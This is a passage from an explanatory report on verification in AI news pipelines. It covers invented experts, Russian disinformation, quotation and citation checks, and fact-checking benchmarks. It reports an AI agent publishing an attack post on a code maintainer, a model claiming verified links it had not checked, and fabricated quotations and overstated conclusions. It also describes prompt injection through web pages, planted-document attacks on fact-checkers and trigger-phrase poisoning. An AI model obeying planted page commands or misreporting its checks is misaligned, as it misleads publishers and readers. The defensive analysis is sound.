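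Invented experts are at least as common. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) reports that Qwoted, a US service that connects journalists with experts, has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts. Some appear not to exist, while others write their answers with AI or comment on subjects they know little about. One banned profile belonged to "James Allen", a finance expert whom CBS News, Business Insider and others had featured dozens of times. Allen has not answered Press Gazette's requests to show that he exists.

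The usual motive is search traffic. A quotation in a respected outlet often comes with a link to the expert's company, and such links raise the company's site in Google's results. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist in Cyprus, was the resident expert of a site that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Tobitt counted more than 30 appearances in recent months, in outlets including Forbes and Vice. Qwoted later removed the profile because its details were false.

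An expert quoted thirty times may still be invented or unqualified, because each outlet may have relied on the ones before it, a form of circular reporting. An agent needs evidence that neither the expert nor the agency promoting them can easily create, such as an entry in a professional register or a university's staff page. It should also check that the qualification fits the subject, because a real accountant may have no special knowledge of vaccines.

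This check also rejects real people. Many therapists have no website, and a witness to a police shooting is unlikely to appear in a professional register. The pipeline loses little by leaving out a quotation from an expert offering general advice, but if it leaves out a quotation from the only witness, it may have to drop the story.

### Planted falsehoods

The best-known attempt to feed false reports to AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of more than 200 websites belonging to a Russian influence operation. According to NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025), the network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year and averages about 18,000 for each of its false claims. An agent that judged a claim by how many pages repeat it would find overwhelming support for any of these.

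Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat such material. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 percent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Its own test found that only 5 percent of 416 answers supported the false claims. Later tests found rates between these two figures or higher. One of them, by the British think tank Demos, analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions and is summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

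| Test | AI systems tested | Answers that passed on the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Leading chatbots | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Four chatbots | 5% |
| NewsGuard, December 2025 | Ten chatbots | 20% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five models | About 17% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Six chatbots | 7% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 20% and 34% |

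The rows measure slightly different things. NPR's 7 percent covers only the answers that never challenged the claim, 12 of 180 according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The GDI figures cover answers that presented the claim as true. Both models in the GDI test mentioned the claim in about 70 percent of answers, but often with a warning or at least the name of the source.

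The questions also differed, which may matter more than the scoring. GDI chose *data voids*, subjects that hardly any reliable source has covered. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, almost all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were responses to narrow questions about details missing from mainstream coverage. Abu-Fadel cites similar research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of those that no fact-checker had addressed.

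BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed in February 2026 that AI systems may repeat a claim that appears on only one web page. He put a page on his own website claiming that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, though Claude did not. Nobody had written about the subject before, so no other page contradicted his.

Local news is full of subjects like this, from zoning appeals to school board elections, and fact-checkers may not have covered them before a pipeline does. Ordinary search isn't a reliable safeguard either. In 18 of the 120 searches in the NPR test, every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the falsehood, so an agent comparing those pages would have found no disagreement.

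The agent must therefore be able to report that it found no acceptable evidence. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes a NewsGuard audit in which chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of questions about controversial news in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of answers containing false claims rose from 18 to 35 percent. A news pipeline that declines when it lacks evidence will publish fewer stories and miss some true ones.

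Attackers can also target the fact-checkers. *Fact2Fiction*, a 2025 paper, tested an attack on systems in which AI agents split a claim into smaller ones and check each against documents they retrieve. The attack misled these systems with planted documents, and it worked better than earlier attacks because it used the systems' explanations of their verdicts. Publishing detailed reasons for every check helps readers judge a publisher's work, but it may also help attackers.

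### Lists of approved and blocked sources

Blocking a known propaganda site is easy, but DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that it works only on what a model retrieves. It does nothing about false articles that were already in the model's training data. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise even large models. However, that experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from getting them to state a false story as fact.

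NewsGuard tested a stricter approach by giving a model its reliability ratings of 35,000 publishers and its database of known false claims, then asking 30 questions about Russian falsehoods. The model repeated none of them. NewsGuard sells both the ratings and the database. The database also held refutations of the kind of claim being tested, so the result is weak evidence of how the approach would handle a new falsehood. A ratings list alone may help much less. When GDI blocked 191 sites in a test with Claude, the sites appeared in 1 of 34 answers instead of 30, but the number of answers agreeing with the false claims hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Claude may have found the claims on sites that weren't on the list.

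An approved list has the opposite fault of excluding anyone new. It will not include a resident who films a flood and posts the video on a personal page, or most start-ups, even though RuntimeWire's agents found several scoops by searching start-ups' own websites. Someone also has to keep either kind of list up to date, because a site can return under a new name, as BNN Breaking did.

As a compromise, the agent could take story ideas from any page but require an approved source or two independent sources to support each claim. After finding the flood video, it could look for a river gauge reading or a fire department statement. If neither exists yet, the pipeline has to wait, and a reporter who can drive to the river will publish first.

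### Web pages that contain instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the pages it reads as one stream of text. It can usually tell them apart, but its design doesn't guarantee this. If a page contains an instruction for AI systems, such as to treat the page's contents as verified, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The instruction can be invisible to human visitors, so an editor who looked at the page might see nothing wrong.

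Everything on a web page, including any commands, is material to assess, because whoever wrote it has no authority over the newsroom. Telling the agent to ignore commands in its sources helps, but this relies on the same model that an attacker is trying to fool. Limiting what the agent can do is safer. An agent that reads the web shouldn't be able to publish articles, send email or change the list of approved sources. It could return only a claim, the exact supporting passage, a link and a date, and an ordinary program could confirm that the passage appears on the page. A planted command might still get a false claim into the notes, but it couldn't mark the claim as verified or publish it.

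These limits make the agent less useful. If it finds that the city clerk could settle a question, it has to pass the request to another agent that is allowed to send email, and each extra handoff can lose information. Filtering out every page that contains a command to AI systems would also block many news stories about prompt injection, because they often quote the commands, so a technology site that used such a filter would have trouble covering the subject.

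## Checking quotations, citations and links

A checker can ask four questions about a sentence that credits a source: whether the cited page exists, whether the quoted words appear on it, whether the named person said them, and whether the page supports the sentence. An ordinary program can answer the first two almost without error if it can read the page. Confirming who said something sometimes takes a phone call. Judging whether a page supports a sentence requires comparing meanings, and language models make many more mistakes at this than a program makes on the first two questions.

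### Does the page exist?

A language model can make up a web address, so the pipeline should request every link before publication. A status code of 200 means the website's server delivered a page, 404 means it found nothing at that address, and 403 means it refused the request. A refusal doesn't suggest that the link is made up, because many sites block automated visitors but admit people. The pipeline should record "could not read" separately from "does not exist" and count neither as a pass.

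A page can also load normally after its publisher has removed the content. Tobitt reports that when the Mississippi Free Press discovered that a columnist was fake, it replaced the column on the page with an editor's note. A program that checked only the status code would still approve a link to that page, so the program should compare the page with the copy that the research agent saved, or at least look for the original headline.

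### Do the quoted words appear on the page?

In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske removed seven paragraphs from an article because they contained invented quotations and experts. According to Tobitt, a journalist had used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article and made up the results. A pipeline can prevent this by making the source text a condition for quoting at all:

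1. When an agent opens a page, an ordinary program saves the full text, the address and the time. If there is no saved text, the article can't quote the page.
2. The program *normalises* the quotation and the source, which means converting both to the same style of quotation marks, dashes and spacing. It should convert apostrophes and not delete them, because deleting them turns "we're" into "were".
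3. It searches the source for the exact words. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, it searches for each part separately and requires the parts to appear in the right order and close together.
4. If it finds the words, it copies them from the source into the article and records where they were.
5. If it doesn't find them, it removes the quotation, or the writing agent turns it into a paraphrase. A paraphrase still credits the person with a view, so a checker has to compare its meaning with the source.

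Web pages contain typos, so a near match is useful for finding the right passage, but the article should then use the source's wording because a small difference can reverse a quotation's meaning. Suppose the minutes of the Tucson meeting quote a council member as saying, "I support cameras near schools, but I can't support this contract." (This quotation is invented.) If the article has "I can support this contract", it differs from the source by two characters out of 29. A program that accepted anything at least 90 percent similar would approve it, even though it means the opposite.

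Exact matching can't detect a quotation taken out of context. An article that quoted the council member as saying "I support cameras near schools" would pass, although it could make an opponent of the contract look like a supporter. Sources in Maier's US survey often complained that human reporters had quoted people out of context. A language model can read the sentences before and after the quotation and judge whether the cut changes the meaning, but it will sometimes be wrong.

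Translated quotations cause the opposite problem, because a genuine one will fail the check. Tobitt quotes Berlingske's editor-in-chief in English and notes that Google translated the words, so a search of the Danish original would not find them. A pipeline can match the Danish sentence exactly, keep it beside the translation, and tell readers that the translation was done by machine. The accuracy of the translation is still a matter of judgement.

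### The Ars Technica quotations

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and a post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* says that a person may have been behind the agent. Ars Technica's article attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog.

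Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, replied that he had not written those words and that Ars Technica had not contacted him. Two days after publication, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". The site had already taken the article down on the day it appeared, according to 404 Media. (TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to February 15, which is the date of the editor's note.)

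Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, gave a different account, reported in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He said he was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages verbatim. The tool refused to process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. His notes ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he did not check against the blog. Ars Technica later dismissed him.

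Edwards's account is probably more accurate, since he knows what he did and Shambaugh was guessing. It's also more worrying for anyone building a pipeline, because it means a model can return false quotations even when it has been given the correct text, as ChatGPT had been.

Searching the blog post for the quoted words would have caught the error, but checking the link would not, because the post existed. 404 Media searched the post for a passage about "communities built on trust and volunteer effort" and found that it wasn't there. An AI checker that compared only meanings might have approved the quotations, since a good paraphrase means the same as the original. A pipeline therefore needs exact matching for quotations, even if its other checks are excellent.

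The blog's block on AI agents might also have kept an automated newsroom's program from saving the post. Under the procedure above, the article could not then have quoted it. That is the right result, but the article would have covered an attack on Shambaugh without using his own words about it, unless someone asked him for a comment.

### Did the named person say it?

Shambaugh reproduced one of the false quotations in full on his blog to deny it, so a program that searched the whole blog for it would find an exact match. The program should search only the page that the article cites, and the check must also establish who is speaking there. A program can read the speaker's name in an official transcript that labels each speaker's words, but a language model has to work out who said what in a news story that quotes four people.

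It also matters who published the page. Anyone who copied Shambaugh's supposed words from Ars Technica that Friday afternoon could have found an exact match in an article on a respected site. To catch the error, a pipeline would have had to search the blog that the article credited.

If an article doesn't name the document a quotation came from, a checker has no obvious place to stop searching, and a failed search of the entire web can't prove that nobody ever said it. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor whose blog contained AI-made quotations, credited invented remarks to eight people. *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) was written by one of the eight, who spent some time looking for a remark about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI Overviews suggested a speech by someone else, which quoted the writer on a different subject. The writer found no trace of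 the remark. Vandermeersch had taken the quotations from a summary of one issue of the magazine, so a search of that issue would have settled the matter in seconds. A pipeline should therefore reject any quotation that doesn't come with a specific document.

Sometimes the person quoted does not exist. Techdirt's *slop journalism* page carries a June 2026 complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. In two months the site had quoted five EFF experts who did not exist. Checking the names against the group's staff list would have flagged all five, and the EFF could then have confirmed that they were invented.

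### Does the page support the sentence?

A link can lead to a real page on the right subject that doesn't support the sentence citing it, and this seems to be common. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and *deep research* agents, which read many web pages and write a report with citations. It split each answer into statements and compared the sources each statement cited with the sources that supported it. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent, depending on the system. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that citations that open and are on topic often still fail a factual check against the page, according to the summary in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026).

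If each of the invented pipeline's 1,000 daily claims had one citation and these rates applied, between 200 and 600 claims would cite a page that doesn't support them. Only 30 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, so most of the badly cited ones would be true, but readers couldn't confirm them by following the link.

Some claims that the cited page doesn't support may be supported by another page the agent read. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests on the same companies' models. The answers were largely based on search results, but some claims came from results that the chatbot had not cited. A pipeline that saves every page it retrieves can search them for the right one and correct the link. The paper also found that claims without support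 in any search result were often inaccurate, so the pipeline should treat those as much more likely to be wrong.

News questions produce similar problems. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Of all the answers, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. In an earlier BBC test, 13 percent of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. The assistants in both tests are now more than a year old, so the exact rates are out of date.

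### Conclusions that are too strong

Checking each sentence against its citation can miss what Singha Roy and colleagues call *smoothing*, a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. Suppose one study found that traffic cameras reduced crashes at three junctions, and another found no effect at a fourth. If an article says "cameras reduce crashes" and cites only the first study, the claim will seem supported even though the evidence as a whole is mixed.

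To measure it, they had a language model pick out the main conclusions of AI-written research reports. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A model then sorted the evidence by topic and scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The test covered seven systems and four sets of research questions. The table gives the results for the largest set, with 404 to 445 conclusions per system.

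| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These percentages depend on a model's scores, which people only partly agreed with. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score 58 percent of the time. One of them agreed with the model on 62 percent of the conclusions it had scored 3 or more. The true rates could therefore be considerably lower, though scoring errors would not easily explain such a large gap between Gemini and the two GPT models.

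One likely cause is that the agents hardly read their sources. Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19 percent), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2 percent). For the rest, Luna worked from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters (roughly 100 words). An excerpt that short may well contain a study's main finding but not its limitations. A program can check the pipeline's log and reject any citation to a page that no agent has opened.

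Opening the pages isn't enough. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write the reports again, giving them the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each conclusion to its evidence, or both.

| What the model received | Luna: materially overstated | Sonnet 5: materially overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
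| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The two changes together removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. Both are easy to make in a news pipeline, although reading full documents takes more computing time. A faster option may be to give the writing agent only the relevant passages, including those that count against its conclusion. In a separate test, revising with such passages improved the reports' scores on experts' criteria at least as much as revising with the full documents, and used a fifth to a tenth as much text. Those criteria measured the quality of the whole report, not smoothing specifically.

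The questions called for long research reports, and many were about machine learning. A story about a council vote relies on fewer documents and draws fewer conclusions, so it probably has less smoothing. Science and health stories are more at risk. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which AI summaries of scientific texts were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that overstated conclusions often used phrases such as "definitively proves" and "the best approach". A program can search drafts for such phrases and send the sentences containing them to a slower checker first.

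### When the model says it has checked

In the Space Daily article that began with "Now I have all the verified sources I need", the model also wrote that it would include "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks to real, verified URLs", Tobitt reports. It was probably repeating an instruction to include four or five verified links. The links may all have been good, but the sentence isn't evidence of that, because a model can write it without opening any of the pages.

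The site gave readers other reasons to trust it that turned out to be worthless. Tangermann (2026) found in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that one of the site's authors, "Dr. Katherine Chen", supposedly a former NASA engineer, did not exist. The site's owner, Brown Brothers Media, admitted that some of its authors' credentials were not real. It also said that human editors now review and approve articles, but Futurism's reporters found that its sites still seemed to be publishing fully AI-generated ones. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that the company had halted publishing by the end of September.

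A pipeline should count a check as done only if the program that carried it out has recorded the result. For a link, the record would contain the address, the time, the status code and a copy of the text. For a quotation, it would also contain the position of the matching words. The writing agent must not be able to create or edit these records, because it could make up a check as easily as it could make up a quotation.

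## Checking claims against evidence, and how often it gets them right

In *automated fact-checking*, a program searches for documents relevant to a claim, including ones the article never mentions, and a language model decides whether they support it. This can catch errors in the pages an article cites, which comparing the article with those pages can't. If a television station reported the Tucson vote as 5–2 and the article copied the mistake, this check could find the council's minutes and catch it. But it also adds a new way to fail, because the program might not find the right documents.

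### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a draft about the Tucson vote contains this sentence: "In a sensible move, it voted 6–1 on Tuesday to reject the contract, which would have cost at least $1.2 million a year." An automated fact-checker usually takes five steps to check it, and each can go wrong. (The sentence, the cost and the errors below are invented.)

| Step | Result for this sentence | Possible error |
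|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | Separate claims about the rejection, the count, the day, the cost and whether the move was sensible | The model drops "at least", which turns a true claim into a false one |
| Make each claim understandable by itself | "The Tucson city council voted on December 1, 2026 to reject a contract for traffic cameras" | The model takes "it" to mean the state legislature, which the previous sentence mentioned |
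| Decide which claims need checking | All except "sensible", which is an opinion | The model skips the cost as a minor detail |
| Retrieve evidence | The council's minutes and two news reports | The search finds only Monday's preview, written before the vote |
| Give a verdict | "Supported" for the rejection | The minutes record that a motion to deny the contract passed 6–1, and the model concludes that the contract passed |

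Most checkers use three or four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence and, in some, conflicting evidence. The last applies when sources disagree, for example if a city memo put the contract's cost at $1.2 million and the vendor's price list put it at $900,000. A cautious pipeline would let a claim through only if the verdict is "supported" and flag the rest.

Even splitting a claim into its parts produces a fair number of errors. In *MERMAID*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model break claims into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the council", "rejected" and "the contract". When they checked 200 of the results by hand, the subject was wrong in 1.5 percent, the relation in 4 percent and the object in 7.3 percent. Depending on how often these errors coincided, between 7.3 and 12.8 percent of the results contained at least one. Cao and colleagues consider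 this acceptable, and their system shows the original claim to the model that gives the verdict, which should limit the damage. But at the same rate, the invented pipeline would garble 73 to 128 of its 1,000 daily claims, when only 30 were wrong to begin with.

Rules for sorting claims can also misclassify them. The checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) ran an extra test on claims about what somebody had said, which it recognised by words such as "declared". It misclassified a claim about the share of Nigerian revenue that goes to states as one of these because it treated "states" as a verb. Across 293 claims, the extra test withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct.

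A model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong verdict. One of the 293 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. A small version of Qwen 3.5 found the sentence that contradicts this and wrote that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence and found 27 cases, across eight of the models, where the verdict contradicted the model's reasoning. In 19 of these, the model's ratings of the individual passages pointed to the correct answer. A program that compares the ratings with the verdict can therefore catch this error, and could often correct it.

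### FEVER and AVeriTeC

Researchers test fact-checkers on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of claims for which people have already decided the correct verdicts. FEVER, published in 2018, set the pattern of retrieving evidence and then giving a verdict. People wrote its 185,445 claims specifically for the benchmark and checked them against Wikipedia. One claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Such claims are short and clear, and the checker only has to search Wikipedia.

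AVeriTeC followed in 2023 and is closer to journalistic fact-checking. Its claims were circulating publicly when 50 fact-checking organisations picked them up, and its evidence comes from the open web. It also added a verdict for conflicting evidence.

Most claims in the AVeriTeC benchmark are false, so scores on it overstate how well checkers work. Pavlíček and colleagues drew a sample of 100 claims to match the benchmark's proportions, and 66 of them were labeled "refuted". A checker that answered "refuted" every time would score 66 percent on that sample.

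The rarer verdicts are much harder to get right. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. These verdicts matter to a newsroom because they show when it should wait or ask someone.

### What expert guidelines add

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) summarises earlier research on AI agents that check facts. Agents were right 54.2 to 72.8 percent of the time when they had to find their own evidence, and more than 81.6 percent of the time when people chose the evidence for them.

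To narrow this gap, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the public guidelines of the fact-checking department at the news agency Agence France-Presse into short instruction files for agents. The files cover tasks such as judging whether two sources are independent or tracing a quotation, and the agent selects the ones it needs at each step. Chen and colleagues added this setup to DEFAME, an existing fact-checking system, and called the result SkillCheck.

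They tested it on 491 AVeriTeC claims, each with an archive of web documents that contained the evidence among many irrelevant pages. A second test used 199 newer claims and live web searches. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with DEFAME's result first in each pair.

| Model | AVeriTeC: DEFAME | AVeriTeC: SkillCheck | Open web: DEFAME | Open web: SkillCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
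| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.4 | 74.2 | 39.7 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9 | 76.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9 | 69.1 | 56.4 | 62.9 |

The guidelines helped every model on both tests, though the AVeriTeC gain for Qwen was small enough to be due to chance. More than half of the AVeriTeC gain for the two GPT models came from guidance on finding evidence, and the rest from guidance on judging it. Giving the models the original guidelines, which agents have to interpret for themselves, raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o-mini.

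SkillCheck cost 0.43 cents per claim with GPT-4o-mini and 7 cents with GPT-4o. At those rates, checking the invented pipeline's 1,000 daily claims would cost about $4 or $70 a day, compared with at least $1,400 for a human checker. Each claim took a little under a minute to check, but a pipeline can check many at once.

In one case, the guidelines turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The claim was that 52 percent of Nigerians live in urban areas. DEFAME found estimates of 53 to 54 percent and accepted it. SkillCheck required a statistic for the exact year, didn't find one, and returned a verdict of not enough evidence. In a news pipeline, that would be a false alarm. Strict standards suit disputed claims, but they could also flag many of the ordinary, approximately correct figures in a draft.

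### Retrieval as the bottleneck

Claude Opus 4.8 appears to be the strongest model with a published AVeriTeC score. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gave it the same claims with no evidence, with passages found by a simple keyword search, and with evidence chosen by people. They also tested it on ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific papers.

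| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Correct on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Correct on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from a keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Evidence chosen by people | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, bad evidence led to far worse results than no evidence. But some of the errors in the middle row may have been reasonable answers. A model given only three irrelevant passages should report that there isn't enough evidence, and the benchmark counts that answer as wrong if the claim is false.

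Memory probably explains much of the 81.0 percent score without evidence. The AVeriTeC claims and articles debunking them were public years before Opus 4.8 came out, so the model may have learned the answers in training. A news pipeline checks claims about events too recent for the model to have learned about in training, so we can't assume it would score as well there.

A much larger study of American politics also found that models do well when given the right document. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. They scored the models by *F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of claims of each kind that a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns a claim to that kind.

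Ordinary models that relied on memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason at length did little better. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini 2.0 models. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

That last result is weaker evidence of fact-checking ability than it seems, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the first three results for 96 percent of the claims, so the model mostly had to recognise it and copy the verdict. GPT-4o had a similar advantage with web search, linking to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers. Published fact-checks can help a pipeline when a politician repeats a debunked statistic, but they won't yet exist for a council vote from the night before.

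Weaker models also have trouble judging the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues gave their small Qwen model the evidence written by AVeriTeC's annotators, and it judged only 65 percent of the claims correctly, no better than always answering "refuted". When it had to search archived web pages, accuracy fell to 36 percent. This drop was partly due to gaps in the archive, which lacked at least one of the pages the annotators had cited for 60 of the 99 claims with a web source.

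Pavlíček and colleagues let the model assess what it had found and search again, which took at least twice as many model calls and brought no clear gain. With Opus 4.8, a second round of searching raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 38.1 to 47.6 percent but lowered it on ClimateCheck. SkillCheck's gains suggest that an operator should first improve what the agent searches for, and add more rounds only if they help in tests.

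### Whether verdicts rest on the evidence

A checker can give the right verdict without relying on the evidence. A model that already rates a claim as true may cite whatever passage it is given and call the claim supported. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by giving models a claim and numbered sentences, and asking for a verdict and the sentences that justify it. A program then deletes those sentences and asks again, four times in all. A checker that relies on the evidence should soon switch to "not enough evidence".

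The table shows how often the models still gave FEVER's original verdict, calculated from Deng and colleagues' scores. It covers only claims that are clearly true or false.

| Model | All evidence present | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
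| Llama 3.1 8B, usual fact-checking training | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to notice missing evidence | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

A verdict that stays the same after one sentence of evidence is deleted may be sound, because another sentence can support the same claim. The verdict is much less likely to be sound after four deletions, yet GPT-4o-mini still gave the original verdict on about a fifth of the claims.

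The last two rows are the most useful for anyone choosing a checker. Both versions of Llama look excellent when the evidence is present, so an ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish them. The version with the usual training, which used only claims paired with their evidence, learned to keep its verdict when the evidence was removed. The better version was also trained on each claim without its evidence, and learned to answer that there wasn't enough.

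On FEVER, relying on memory rarely hurts accuracy, because facts such as where Queen was formed don't change. In news, a model's memory may be outdated, supplying last year's mayor or the cost of an earlier contract. The models in the table are small or old, and newer ones may do better. An operator can test whether they do by running the same test on a sample of the pipeline's own claims.

### Scores for newer models

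Some published research covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but there are few results for models released since. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites figures from October 2026 on a related task, summarising a supplied document. Among the latest models from four leading companies, hallucination rates ranged from 6.5 percent to 19.2 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a higher rate (12.1 percent) than its older Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0 percent). A publisher therefore can't assume that replacing a model with its successor will improve the checks, and should test the new one first.

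Charts are one area where the newest models clearly lead. In *SciTrue* (2026), models checked scientific claims against tables and figures. Claude Fable 5 scored only 1.8 points lower on figures than on tables, and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 points lower, while a smaller open model scored 14.4 points lower. Some changes, such as swapped labels in a chart's legend, fooled models.

Cao and colleagues' tests come closest to what a news pipeline needs, because three of their benchmarks consist of claims from AI-written answers. With GPT-5-mini, their system had F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.91 on true claims but only 0.67 to 0.71 on false ones. An F1 of 0.7 on false claims could mean, for example, that the checker catches 70 percent of them and that 70 percent of the claims it flags are false. If false claims were rarer, as they are in the invented pipeline, the same checker would have a lower F1 on them.

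### Why a benchmark score doesn't carry over

Fact-checking organisations choose claims that are widely shared, disputed and probably wrong, whereas a news draft consists mostly of routine statements, such as who chaired a meeting, and nearly all of them are true. Some of these statements are easier to judge than a politician's half-truth, but they can be harder to find evidence for, because often the only record is one document on a city's website and nobody has published a fact-check of the claim.

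A model can also score well on a benchmark because of a bias that causes errors on other data. Usmanova and colleagues found that models chose "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC, where it is usually the right answer. One version of Llama 3.1 labeled more than 85 percent of a set of climate claims "refuted". A checker with that bias would flag almost every claim in the invented pipeline, where 97 percent of the claims are true.

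On everyday questions, the bias ran the other way, toward yes. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Chinese search and AI systems on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search logs. When the systems gave a definite answer, their overall accuracy was similar, ranging from 73.2 to 78.9 percent. But the three language models were right more than 77 percent of the time when the true answer was yes, and less than 65 percent when it was no. Search engines, judged by the first result with a clear answer, were right more than 88 percent of the time when the true answer was yes, and between 32 and 45 percent when it was no.

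A checker with this bias would miss many false claims while its overall accuracy looked respectable. (An AI model, DeepSeek-R1, decided the correct answers from a single passage for each question, and it was also one of the systems tested. Some of the errors may therefore be in the answer key.)

A system that does well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, SANCTUARY, the runner-up in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, got 70.9 percent of the AVeriTeC claims right but only 37.0 percent of the ClimateCheck claims. A simple program that used only the words in the claim, without any evidence, got 60.2 percent of the ClimateCheck claims right.

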